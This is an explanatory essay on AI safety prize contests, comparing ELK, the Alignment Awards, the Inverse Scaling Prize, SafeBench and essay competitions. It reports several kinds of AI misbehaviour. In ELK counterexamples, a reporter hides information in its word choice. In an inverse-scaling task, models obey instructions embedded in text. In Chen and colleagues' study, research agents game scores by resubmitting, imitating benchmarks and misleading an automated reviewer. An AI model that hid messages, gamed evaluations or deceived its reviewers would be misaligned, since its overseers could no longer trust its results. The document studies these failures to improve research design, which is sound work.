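Nobody had a solution to compare entries with, so the organisers judged each proposed training method by looking for a counterexample, meaning a possible situation in which the method would still produce a human simulator. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a method earned at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample listed so far. The prize could reach $50,000 if the organisers had not considered the idea before and it either was promising enough or needed a new idea to break. They could also publish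 new counterexamples during the contest, which later entries then had to handle.

One group of entries, for example, proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A direct translator's answers depend on what really happened to the diamond, while a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video looks the same. But a reporter could vary its answers by using the model's internal state as a source of random numbers. The organisers had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these entries received honourable mentions.

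Other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with some task. Random answers wouldn't obviously help, but the reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. The organisers thought this would almost always be possible, so they didn't award prizes to entries with this weakness either. Some entrants then restricted the wording and required the answers to be consistent with each other. To defeat these versions, the organisers had to assume the reporter could hide messages in its answers about things nobody had observed, such as events on the dark side of the moon. They considered this a substantial extra assumption, so they awarded these versions prizes.

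The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the contest received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. The full prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody received $50,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised the organisers, but most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered. About 90% of the submissions fell into a few families of proposals.

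Judging was difficult even with such an explicit rule. Some entries failed because of a counterexample that had the same structure as a listed one but wasn't technically identical, so it was unclear whether they deserved a prize. The Alignment Research Center acknowledged that it made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It didn't have time to correct its mistakes.

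One participant objected to the rule that a single imaginable failure defeats a proposal, and thought it more natural to rank methods by how much they would reduce the chance of misalignment. A method that works in most realistic situations could be very valuable and still win nothing. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defended the rule in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. Theoretical alignment research gives little feedback, he argued, so researchers can easily spend years on insights that only seem important. Rejecting an idea as soon as anyone finds a way for it to fail lets them go through many ideas quickly. This seems a good reason to use the rule for research, though it doesn't show that the winning methods are the most useful ones.

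Karnofsky wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people whom the Alignment Research Center, then just Christiano and Mark Xu, might hire. The organisers also wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to contribute. They answered basic questions and commented on rough outlines, which few prize sponsors do. Karnofsky was not a specialist, but according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, his own proposals would have earned $15,000 if he had not been on the Center's board.

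The problem remained unsolved. The Alignment Research Center later said that its approach to ELK centred on a different open problem, which was how to formalise the presumption that quantities are independent. That problem does not appear among the main families of contest entries. A sponsor with a philosophical question may benefit most from copying the judging method, since philosophers already test definitions and theories against counterexamples, but the method only works if the sponsor has someone who can produce good counterexamples.

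### The Alignment Awards

The Alignment Awards, which announced their winners in 2023, offered prizes for work on two problems. The first, goal misgeneralisation, happens when an AI system competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere. The second, the shutdown problem, is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to make them press it or stop them from pressing it, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

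The organisers said they would generally prefer precise grading criteria, but that nobody had defined these problems well enough to write any. They chose the questions they considered central and relied on expert judges. The contest drew 118 submissions. Seven won prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five more received $1,000 each, about $66,000 in total.

A vague question can still have an answer that is easy to check. Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two attractive rules for an agent's choices conflict with each other. The first is that the agent prefers the action with the higher expected score when two actions carry the same chance of shutdown. The second is that the agent prefers an action that scores higher both if shutdown happens and if it doesn't, whatever the chance of shutdown. An agent that follows the second rule won't give up any of its score to influence whether it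 gets shut down.

The proof uses four actions. These numbers illustrate the conflict:

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| B | 90% | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| D | 10% | 11 | 1 | 2.0 |

The agent must prefer A to B because they carry the same chance of shutdown and A has the higher expected score. It must prefer B to C because B scores higher in both cases. It must prefer C to D because they carry the same chance of shutdown and C has the higher expected score. But it must also prefer D to A because D scores higher in both cases. These preferences are circular, so no agent can follow both rules and have coherent preferences. The judge Nate Soares expected the result to be useful for analysing proposed solutions, since each must give up one of the rules.

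Elliott Thornley won the largest prize, $16,000, for more general theorems about the shutdown problem and a proposed solution. He suggested training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which someone presses the shutdown button at different times. He listed several weaknesses of the idea and planned to keep working on it.

The judges also awarded prizes to entries that showed understanding but did not offer a promising solution. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a mathematical framework for goal misgeneralisation. John Wentworth, one of the judges, did not find the proposal particularly promising and said that Ruthenis knew this, but he praised Ruthenis's unusually strong grasp of one part of the problem. If the judges had strictly required a solution, they would have had to reject both this entry and Snyder's.

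When a prize's criteria are subjective, outsiders have to trust the judges. One machine learning researcher counted only one first-author paper at a top conference among the four judges announced at the start, and thought the panel would look strange to people outside the alignment community. The organisers replied that they had picked the judges for their knowledge of these two problems, and that established researchers weren't the main audience. Someone helping with the Inverse Scaling Prize shared the concern, but thought that prize's more precise rubric and larger, more varied panel reduced the problem there.

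### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Language models usually improve as developers train larger ones on more data. The Inverse Scaling Prize was for finding tasks on which larger models did worse, because these might reveal flaws in how developers train models. Entrants had to submit at least 300 test examples, explain why the task mattered, and show how GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. The organisers offered a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and up to ten third prizes of $5,000. Entrants in the first of the two rounds could use the reviewers' feedback to improve their work for the second.

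The contest drew 99 submissions, 50 in the first round and 49 in the second. McKenzie and colleagues report that the organisers awarded 11 third prizes, one more than planned, and no higher prizes. Each third prize was worth $5,000, so the contest awarded $55,000 of a possible $250,000. Many tasks showed inverse scaling but offered too little convincing evidence that the failure would matter in the real world.

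The winning tasks were mostly easy for people. One, Memo Trap, asked models to complete a famous saying with an unusual last word. Larger models were more likely to give the familiar ending. Another told models to capitalise sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. Performance improved with size at first, but beyond a certain point larger models increasingly followed those instructions. The organisers warned that attackers could use this weakness to extract private data from chatbots.

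The checks missed some weaknesses in the winning entries. In a task about logical deduction, the correct answer to every question was "Yes". Smaller models scored near 100% and larger ones near 0%, but this could happen if smaller models favoured "Yes" by default and larger ones favoured "No". Human checkers could not find this problem by checking the labels, because each label was correct.

Later models reversed many of the results. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues tested the 11 winning tasks on larger models from Google's PaLM family and report that performance fell and then recovered on six of them. McKenzie and colleagues count seven, but note that on three of these, including Memo Trap, the larger PaLM models still did worse than the small ones. GPT-4 did well on the deduction task and at least three others, but poorly on Memo Trap. Adding one worked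 example to the prompt also removed the downward trend on every task that had shown it in Wei and colleagues' tests.

The contest was still useful. Its tasks helped researchers discover that trends in small models can reverse in larger ones, which matters for predicting how future systems will behave. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) also cites the contest's datasets as part of its motivation for building tasks on which models do worse when they use more computation to answer. But the reversals suggest that the organisers were right to hold back the larger prizes.

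### SafeBench and the ARC Prize

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, ran the SafeBench competition from March 2024 to February 2025. Entrants submitted benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, on robustness, monitoring, alignment or safety applications. The benchmarks had to separate safety clearly from general ability, because otherwise people could raise their safety scores by building more capable models. Entrants normally had to publish their data, but the organisers decided case by case for benchmarks of dangerous capabilities, since publishing the data might do harm.

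The AI Safety Newsletter's *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring* reports that the competition drew nearly 100 submissions and that eight winners shared $250,000 from the funder Schmidt Sciences. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025) describes one winner of a $50,000 prize, AgentDojo, a framework the company built with ETH Zurich to test how useful and secure AI agents remain under attack.

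The four contests compare as follows.

| Contest | Entries | Largest single prize offered | Largest single prize paid | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELK | 197 | $50,000 | $20,000 | $274,000 | about $1,400 |
| Alignment Awards | 118 | not fixed by a formula | $16,000 | about $66,000 | about $560 |
| Inverse Scaling Prize | 99 | $100,000 | $5,000 | $55,000 | about $560 |
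| SafeBench | nearly 100 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 | about $2,500 |

SafeBench promised a fixed number of prizes for the best entries, so it paid out all its prize money. The ELK contest and the Inverse Scaling Prize required entries to meet set standards, and did not award their largest prizes because no entry met the standards for them.

SafeBench could also attract entrants more easily, because building a benchmark is ordinary machine learning research and leads to a publication whether or not it wins. Entrants could submit a paper they had already written, provided it came out after the contest opened. The Center for AI Safety's experience with SafeBench fits the idea that people enter contests readily when the topic is already close to mainstream research. The effect of the prize money is hard to judge, since some of these benchmarks would probably have existed anyway. No eligible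 benchmark had been public for much more than a year when the judges announced the winners, so they had to estimate how useful each one would become.

The ARC Prize, which has no connection to the Alignment Research Center, shows how a sponsor can make a less familiar problem easy for researchers to start working on. It rewards progress on tests of general reasoning. The 2026 contest includes ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which an AI system has to work out what the goal is. People find these games easy, but AI systems did very poorly on them when the benchmark came out. The organisers keep some of the games hidden so that entrants can't win by memorising them.

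ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the first mid-contest award, $37,500 for the top three open-source entries. The second- and third-placed entrants had built on the organisers' template, and anyone could then copy and improve the winning code. Rewarding open-source entries mid-contest is a practical version of Delaney's remedy for secrecy. Keeping some games hidden also seems to matter, since the third-placed entrant found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores.

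An ARC Prize entrant can start from working code, receive a score and try again without having an opinion about why the benchmark matters. Karnofsky, by contrast, expected most people who tried the ELK contest to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. A sponsor can make a contest like ELK easier to enter by providing examples, templates and quick feedback. But scoring entries with a hidden test requires someone to know the correct answers in advance, which isn't possible for many of the most neglected questions.

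Companies and research groups also run contests that pay people for getting past AI systems' safeguards. Success in these contests is usually easy to recognise.

### When AI systems can do the work

Problems that can be scored automatically are also good problems to give to AI systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known failures of language models that public benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes, and shared the result with the other agents.

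The scoring rule is a good example of a carefully stated target. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then combined the results from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities. Another benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement was real.

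These precautions seem to have been necessary. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. With the full rule, the leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The participants could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates its performance. Researchers at the leading AI companies might also have done better with more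 time and stronger incentives.

An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training, while eight hours from one researcher cost $1,200. Agents this cheap would make even a small prize worth entering many times. The sponsor could also skip the prize and run the agents directly.

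Prizes would then lose much of their advantage over direct funding, although they might still produce a wider range of ideas. The agents tended to settle on one standard approach to each failure, and used essentially the same technique in 98% of their attempts to reduce flattery. But human entrants don't guarantee variety either, since those in the ELK contest converged on a few approaches.

AI entrants can game a target too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data that imitated the benchmarks, or tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved their plans. Only the lucky resubmissions reached the top three on a leaderboard, and none became a reported result. These agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the same safeguards might work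 less well against a system that tried harder.

None of this carries over easily to problems without a reliable score. Chen and colleagues name eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as an example of work that is hard to supervise. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research on such problems could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. They say this could happen even if the AI systems were not trying to sabotage the research. Delaney hopes that advanced AI will eventually help judge prizes, which would save a lot of expert time. But in a contest like ELK, an AI judge might miss the same errors as the AI entrants.

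Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that improve the scores, and people refine the results. The agents have no score to improve when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test for it. If research comes to be divided this way, prizes will become less useful for solving well-measured problems and more useful for finding good ways to measure neglected ones, as SafeBench tried to do.

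## Prizes for essays and arguments

Many neglected questions have no benchmark, and a single counterexample rarely settles them. A sponsor who wants work on such a question usually asks for essays and appoints a panel to choose the best. The panel must rely on its own judgement because it has no proof or score to check its choice against. This makes Delaney's worry about entrants who try to impress the panel more serious.

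### The competition on wisdom and philosophy

The closest thing to a trial of Dai's idea was a 2024 competition in which Owen Cotton-Barratt, working with the research group AI Impacts, offered $25,000 for writing on how to automate wise and philosophical thinking. In *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, he described wisdom as thinking that is good at avoiding large-scale errors, and philosophy as trying to find answers by thinking when nobody can observe them. He worried that AI systems might learn to act cleverly before they could act wisely. Donors provided the money, and Cotton-Barratt named Dai as one of five judges.

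Entrants could submit writing of any length that had not been published before 2024, though Cotton-Barratt mainly had in mind essays of 500 to 5,000 words. He suggested questions in four categories: automating wisdom, automating philosophy, planning the research that will eventually be needed, and finding institutions to do it. The judges would look for an important topic, good analysis or new ideas, clear writing, and work that others could build on. They would read entries for the main prizes without knowing who wrote them, as far as feasible.

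AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports that the competition drew 90 entries, only one of which was obviously just the work of a language model. Dai withdrew from the formal judging because of timing issues. The remaining judges were two academic philosophers, a researcher who studies the decision theories of AI systems, and the chief executive of Elicit, a company that builds AI tools for reasoning.

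The organisers had planned a first prize of $10,000, a second prize of $5,000, four category prizes of $2,000 and four runner-up prizes of $500. The judges agreed more about which four entries were best than about their order, so the organisers instead divided $20,000 among those four according to the judges' average views. Rudolf Laine received $7,000, Thane Ruthenis $6,000, Chris Leong $4,000 and Gabriel Recchia $3,000. The remaining $5,000 went to ten runners-up. The organisers dropped the category prizes because many entries belonged in several categories.

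Four careful judges could pick out a leading group but had trouble ranking the entries within it, so paying the winner twice as much as the runner-up would have depended on the least reliable part of their judgment. A sponsor of a similar contest could announce several equal prizes from the start to avoid changing the terms after people had entered.

The prize money came to about $280 per entry. The contest model predicts that each entrant will do work worth about that much, or five to six hours at $50 an hour. Most people would need longer to write a serious essay on such a subject, so many entrants probably had other reasons to write.

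### What the judges thought of the winners

AI Impacts published the judges' criticism along with their praise, which sponsors of essay prizes rarely do. Laine argued that much of wisdom comes from amortised optimisation, which means solving a problem with stored results of past experience instead of searching through the options on the spot. Linh Chi Nguyen, the decision theory researcher, found the essay easy to trust because Laine kept answering or at least acknowledging objections, but she saw no big original idea in it.

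David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, disputed Laine's main claim. He argued that someone who blindly copies a harmful custom also relies on the stored results of past experience, so something else must separate wise judgements from unwise ones. He thought it was careful reasoning that other people can inspect. He advised anyone who read Laine to also read Delaney, a runner-up who had won $500 for arguing against the competition's premise. Delaney thought that people have to take wise intuitions on faith, whereas early advanced AI systems should give reasons that humans can check.

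Ruthenis, who had also won $11,000 in the Alignment Awards, defined philosophy as the process of finding new ways to divide the world into domains that people can study separately. All three judges who commented on his essay found it thought-provoking, but they had strong reservations:

- Nguyen thought the essay stated many claims without arguing for them, and "wouldn't want people to read it without applying a strong critical lens".
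- Manley thought the definition covered one characteristic thing that philosophers do, and that theoretical physicists do it too.
- Bradford Saad, a philosopher at Oxford, thought that Ruthenis had theorised about philosophy without showing much familiarity with the discipline, and had given up too much caution for the sake of boldness.

Saad also noted that he had already met many of the interesting ideas in Ruthenis's essay in the writings of the rationalist community around LessWrong. He knew those writings only moderately well, and suspected that if he had not known them at all, like many of his colleagues, he would have greatly overestimated the essay's originality. Nguyen, by contrast, suspected that scholars had already discussed many of the same ideas in literature that Ruthenis did not cite. When work spans two fields, a panel from one can easily reward ideas that are familiar in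 the other, so a prize for metaphilosophy would need judges who read both literatures.

The judges also wanted different things. Recchia had proposed building datasets to train and test skills such as noticing errors and misleading statements. Nguyen considered this promising but not very original, while Saad wanted more people to write sensible, straightforward proposals like it and fewer to attempt grand theories. Leong had compared four ways to train wise AI systems. Nguyen found the comparison useful but was not convinced by Leong's case for his favoured method, training a system to imitate people whom its developers consider wise.

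Their overall verdict was mixed. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Elicit's chief executive, wanted work that clarifies the concepts, reasons soundly, and connects to experiments or working tools. He estimated that the essays had one to one and a half of these features on average. He also thought the original announcement included some excellent questions that none of the essays seemed to address directly. After reading the entries, Saad was more convinced that big theoretical insights about automating philosophy are extremely hard to reach, but also more optimistic about narrower work. He hoped that senior philosophers such as David Chalmers and Timothy Williamson would work with AI researchers on the foundational questions. A top prize of a few thousand dollars seems unlikely to change the plans of such senior people.

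These comments are relevant to Dai's fear of attracting attention from people who think poorly. The competition brought in at least a dozen people whose work specialists were willing to criticise in detail and recommend to others, though it did not produce a breakthrough. It is weaker evidence about his fear of sending the wrong signal, because he was not paying for the prizes.

### What the winners did next

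The judges sent their comments to the winners before the announcement and gave them time to revise. Laine split his long essay into three parts. Leong divided his in two and put less emphasis on imitation. Recchia added detail about what the datasets should contain and linked to a project that builds them. This seems an easy way to get more from an essay prize, since the judges had to form these opinions anyway.

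Leong kept working on the subject after the competition. In a comment under the results, he announced a related project for AI Safety Camp, a programme that assembles teams to work on a proposed topic. He then led a team with three other people, working on AI systems that give wise advice. Afterwards he started a weekly series of posts, Wise AI Wednesdays, hoping to make the topic a subfield of AI safety. By then his views had changed considerably, but he republished Cotton-Barratt's original announcement in one post because he thought it was still a good introduction and did not want people to forget it.

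The part-time project involved only four people, but McAleese counted just eight in all of agent foundations. Leong might have done this work without the prize. Still, the competition gave him readers, detailed criticism and a credential to show when recruiting a team, all of which Dai lacked when he worked alone.

### The Future Fund's offer of $1.5 million

The largest essay prizes in AI safety were instead meant to find out whether the funder's own beliefs about AI were wrong. The funder was the Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In September 2022, it published three of these beliefs as probabilities in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022) and offered to pay anyone who persuaded it to change them. In these probabilities, AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant roughly AI that could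 do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Fund's estimate | Estimate needed for $500,000 | Estimate needed for $1.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| If people develop AGI by 2070, losing control of it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| People will develop AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| People will develop AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

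Beckstead and colleagues said they offered so much because the answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars in grants, and because they wanted a "bold and decisive" test of prizes as a form of philanthropy. They also hoped to find out whether experts who dismissed concern about AI could explain the errors in it if paid to. Smaller prizes would reward essays that did not change any estimate much: $200,000 for a new standard reference or a standard critique, $50,000 for each of the three most informative entries, and at least three awards of $15,000.

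The thresholds made it easier to win by arguing for less risk. One can measure how strong an argument must be by how much it has to change the odds, p/(1 − p). Raising the first estimate from 15% to 75% would have earned $1.5 million, and so would lowering it to 3%. The increase multiplies the odds by 17, from about 0.18 to 3, while the decrease divides them by less than 6. The $500,000 prizes had the same asymmetry, with factors of about 3 for raising the estimate and 2.3 for lowering it.

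The Fund would be judging challenges to its own beliefs, and Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI safety would admit a mistake. They therefore arranged for a separate panel of superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, to review some of the popular entries. If the panel thought the Fund had overlooked a deserving entry, the Fund would award it a prize too. The panel could only add winners, so it could not stop the Fund from rewarding an argument that was persuasive but wrong. The Fund also did not plan to read every entry and would rely partly on people it trusted to point out good ones, so an unknown author first had to get noticed.

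The test was never finished, because FTX filed for bankruptcy and the Future Fund's staff resigned in November 2022, about halfway through the three months that entrants had to write. Beckstead added a note to the announcement saying that the prizes would very probably not be paid, and suggested that people save their work for a contest that Open Philanthropy was planning. Entrants to any prize do their work before the sponsor pays, so they bear the risk that it can't. Delaney advises anyone who sets up a prize to hold the money in a reputable vehicle with very little risk of bankruptcy.

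### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy partly rescued this work with a new prize. People who had started writing for the Future Fund were unsure whether to publish, because they did not know if published work would be eligible. In December, Open Philanthropy (2022) said it would accept anything published since the Future Fund's announcement in September, and that people did not need to hold back. Basil Halperin, who had asked about eligibility, later shared a first prize.

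Open Philanthropy (2023) offered $225,000 in six prizes for essays on either the chance of AGI by 2043 or the chance that it leads to catastrophe. The judges, all Open Philanthropy employees, gave two thirds of the weight to how much an essay changed their beliefs and one third to how well it clarified the concepts. Open Philanthropy kept the judges' names secret so that entrants would not tailor their essays to one judge's opinions, but it published the range of the judges' estimates, from about 10% to 45% for AGI by 2043 and from 5% to 50% for catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070.

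The philosopher David Thorstad objected to the choice of judges. He considered Open Philanthropy's views on AI strong and unusual, and said a foundation running a scientific prize would normally put at most one or two of its own people on the panel. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, replied that he shared the concern about groupthink and had considered outside judges. He decided against them because the aim was to change Open Philanthropy's thinking, and an outsider could not easily represent its point of view.

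Other commenters agreed with Schukraft that only Open Philanthropy can say which arguments it finds informative. Thorstad answered that the contest would then produce arguments that Open Philanthropy finds compelling, which may not be the ones that actually are. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. An inside panel suits a funder who wants advice. Thorstad's sort of panel would be more useful to someone trying to establish a neglected topic among outsiders, because few outsiders care what persuaded the sponsor.

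According to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the contest drew 135 submissions. These are the winners:

| Prize | Winner | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no evidence that AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead |
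| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI systems are very unlikely to deceive their developers about their goals by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable cases can supply starting estimates for the risk of an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI trained to imitate people probably poses no threat to humanity's survival |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Allowing for uncertainty about each step in the argument for AI risk gives a lower estimate |

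Open Philanthropy awarded a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, which Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its views on AI.

Leong, who won a prize himself the following year, pointed out that these choices made Open Philanthropy look less worried about AI than before. Schukraft replied that the entries had not moved the judges' views very much. The contest had asked for the best challenges to their beliefs, so he wasn't surprised that the winners were more sceptical than the judges. Another commenter wanted this explanation at the top of Open Philanthropy's announcement. To that reader, and probably to many others, Open Philanthropy seemed to be retreating from the problem just when it had become urgent. "I'm really quite upset about this," the commenter wrote. A third person assumed this was only "unfortunate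 optics", but still wanted to know how the essays had influenced the judges.

Schukraft's reply shows that the contest paid $225,000 for essays that together changed the judges' minds little, even though its main criterion was how far an essay changed them. Like SafeBench, the contest had promised a fixed set of prizes. The same essays would probably have earned only the smaller awards under the Future Fund's thresholds.

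Schukraft had warned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and that another panel might reasonably have chosen differently, but he did not say which arguments the judges had found useful. Mowshowitz, who had helped run the AI Alignment Prize, therefore expected that almost nobody would know what to do with the results, and that much of the work by entrants and judges would be wasted. He had published a rebuttal of the essay on financial markets, and regretted that he had not thought to enter it. Zach Stein-Perlman, another reader, worried that people would trust the winning essays because of Open Philanthropy's standing. A year later, with about a tenth of the money, AI Impacts avoided much of these problems by publishing what each judge liked and disliked.

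### Paying for persuasion

In 2022, the Center for AI Safety offered $20,000 for short arguments that AI risk is real and important. It wanted paragraphs and one-line statements that would persuade people who were not yet convinced, such as machine learning researchers and policymakers. It reports receiving over 800 submissions, many of them drawn from existing work. It used 29 volunteers to narrow these down, checked the facts, and published roughly the best tenth. The prize money came to about $250 for each of the roughly 80 published entries.

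When the organisers announced the competition on LessWrong, a commenter complained that it paid for arguments designed to convince people, whether or not they were true, that it paid for only one side, and that it asked for one-liners. The commenter accepted that the competition might still be worth running, but thought such projects should meet some public disapproval so that people don't start them lightly. The site's moderators then took the announcement off the front page, which they reserve for writing that explains things.

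The organisers answered that they would reject misleading arguments and wanted arguments that were both sound and effective. This deals with false statements but not with one-sided selection of true ones. A reader who sees 80 good arguments for a conclusion and none against it learns little about how strong the overall case is. One suggestion was to give half the money to the best arguments on the other side, but someone objected that this would pay for opponents' rhetorical tools. Another was to test whether people could accurately describe the case for AI safety after hearing an argument, rather than whether they agreed with it.

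That test would also suit an illegible problem such as metaphilosophy. The Center for AI Safety took a step in this direction in August 2022, when it offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 for explanations that drew on several sources and that a newcomer could understand. A commenter calculated that an excellent piece could take more than 100 hours, so even a winner could earn less than $20 an hour.

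### Small contests and finding talent

Essay prizes can also help a sponsor find talented people. A commenter named Austin, replying to Delaney's article in August 2026, wrote that he had become more pessimistic about essay prizes since the days of the Future Fund, but still thought prizes were very good at revealing talent. He believed that sponsors overrate the size of the prize and underrate the work of running a contest, such as approaching possible entrants, making it easy to take part and giving fast feedback. He thought the review contest on the blog Astral Codex Ten, for example, had found better writing than some of Open Philanthropy's very well-paid prizes (those for criticism and for exploring new causes, not the AI contest). He also recalled an essay competition that the prediction market company Manifold ran with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He thought ChinaTalk had hired the winner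 as an editor, but was not certain.

Astral Codex Ten's *Non-Book Review Contest 2025 Winners* (2025) lists prizes of $2,500, $1,000 and $500. Finalists also get a link to their blogs and the right to propose articles. The host usually rejects these proposals, but he names three people who succeeded, so the contest leads to further work for a few writers. Reaching a popular blog's readers is probably worth more to most entrants than $500.

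Dwarkesh Patel ran a closer test of Austin's idea in 2026. His *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* offered three prizes totalling $20,000 for answers of up to 1,000 words to one of four questions, such as how AI companies will make a profit. He said that he wanted to hire a research collaborator, and that a job advertisement would have brought him a thousand CVs but no way to tell who could make sense of unfamiliar technical arguments. He encouraged people to enter even if they lacked expertise.

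The number of entries supports Austin's view of money.

| Contest | Entries | Prize money | Money per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Arguments Competition | over 800 | $20,000 | about $25 |
| Dwarkesh's blog prize | over 600 | $20,000 | about $33 |
| Wisdom and philosophy | 90 | $25,000 | about $280 |
| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest | 135 | $225,000 | about $1,670 |

Open Philanthropy offered 11 times as much prize money as Dwarkesh but received less than a quarter as many essays. This is partly because a 1,000-word answer takes less time to write than a long analysis of AI risk. Dwarkesh also had a large audience and promised to publish the winning essay, so a less famous sponsor offering the same $20,000 could not expect as many entries.

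The winners fit Austin's view less well. Dwarkesh's *Blog prize winners* names Jassi Pannu, an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on preparing for pandemics; Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize; and Michael Li, a master's student in public policy at Harvard. Pannu and Erdil already had established careers, and neither seems a likely candidate for a job as a research collaborator. Dwarkesh did not report a hire when he announced the results. In the comments, readers criticised two of the three essays, and one reader accused Li of using AI to write his.

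A contest open to everyone will often reward people who are already successful, as the AI Alignment Prize did. But a sponsor who is recruiting can also hire entrants who didn't win. In Dwarkesh's contest, about 600 of them had each written 1,000 words on a hard question he chose, and the best candidate might be a student who came twentieth. Cotton-Barratt kept this option open in the wisdom and philosophy competition by telling entrants that he might contact them about conferences or research positions. For Dai, who has questions but no colleagues, a list of 90 people willing to write about those questions could be more useful than the winning essays.

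## Low-quality entries and how organisers sort them

A long list of entrants helps a sponsor only if the sponsor can find the good ones. Dai feared that publicity would bring him too much low-calibre attention, meaning interest from people whose contributions take more time to read than they are worth. By this definition, reading time matters as much as the entrant's ability, so a mediocre essay may be worth reading if it takes a judge ten minutes but not if it takes a whole day.

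### Who responds to more money

Vladimir Slepnev, who ran the AI Alignment Prize with Mowshowitz, guessed that ten times the prize money would mostly attract bad entries. Marie Buhl, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, raised a related doubt in 2022, when a colleague was looking into an alignment prize worth tens of millions of dollars or more. She pointed out that people with established careers in computer science probably earn well already and lose a lot by switching topics. Those who respond most to money may therefore not be the best researchers.

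Whether she is right depends partly on the judges. Suppose an entry takes ten hours and the prize is $5,000. Someone who values their time at $50 an hour needs a 10% chance of winning to break even, while someone who values it at $200 an hour needs a 40% chance. If the judges recognise good work, the researcher with the higher rate may well have that chance. But if they choose almost at random, everyone has about the same chance, and only people who put a low value on their time have a financial reason to enter. Poor judging can therefore lower the quality of the entries as well as the winners.

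The colleague was more hopeful in a Rethink Priorities investigation, which took about 16 hours and was described as very preliminary. It cited a common view that the top 1–5% of researchers produce most of the valuable insights. The colleague expected a major prize to attract brilliant people from other fields if the organisers aimed it at them, and one such entrant could make up for many weak ones.

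The ELK contest is a partial test of Slepnev's guess. Its largest prize was ten times the total that the AI Alignment Prize first promised, yet the quality of the entries surprised its organisers. But entrants had to understand a difficult technical problem before they could write anything, which probably put off many people who only wanted the money.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A small contest receives 40 entries, of which 20% are good. With more money and publicity, it would receive 400, of which 4% are good. In both cases, the judge spends an hour on each entry and passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones.

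| | Small contest | Large contest |
|---|---|---|
| Good entries | 8 | 16 |
| Bad entries | 32 | 384 |
| Good entries passed | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| Bad entries passed | 3.2 | 38.4 |
| Good share of what passes | 67% | 25% |
| Reading time | 40 hours | 400 hours |

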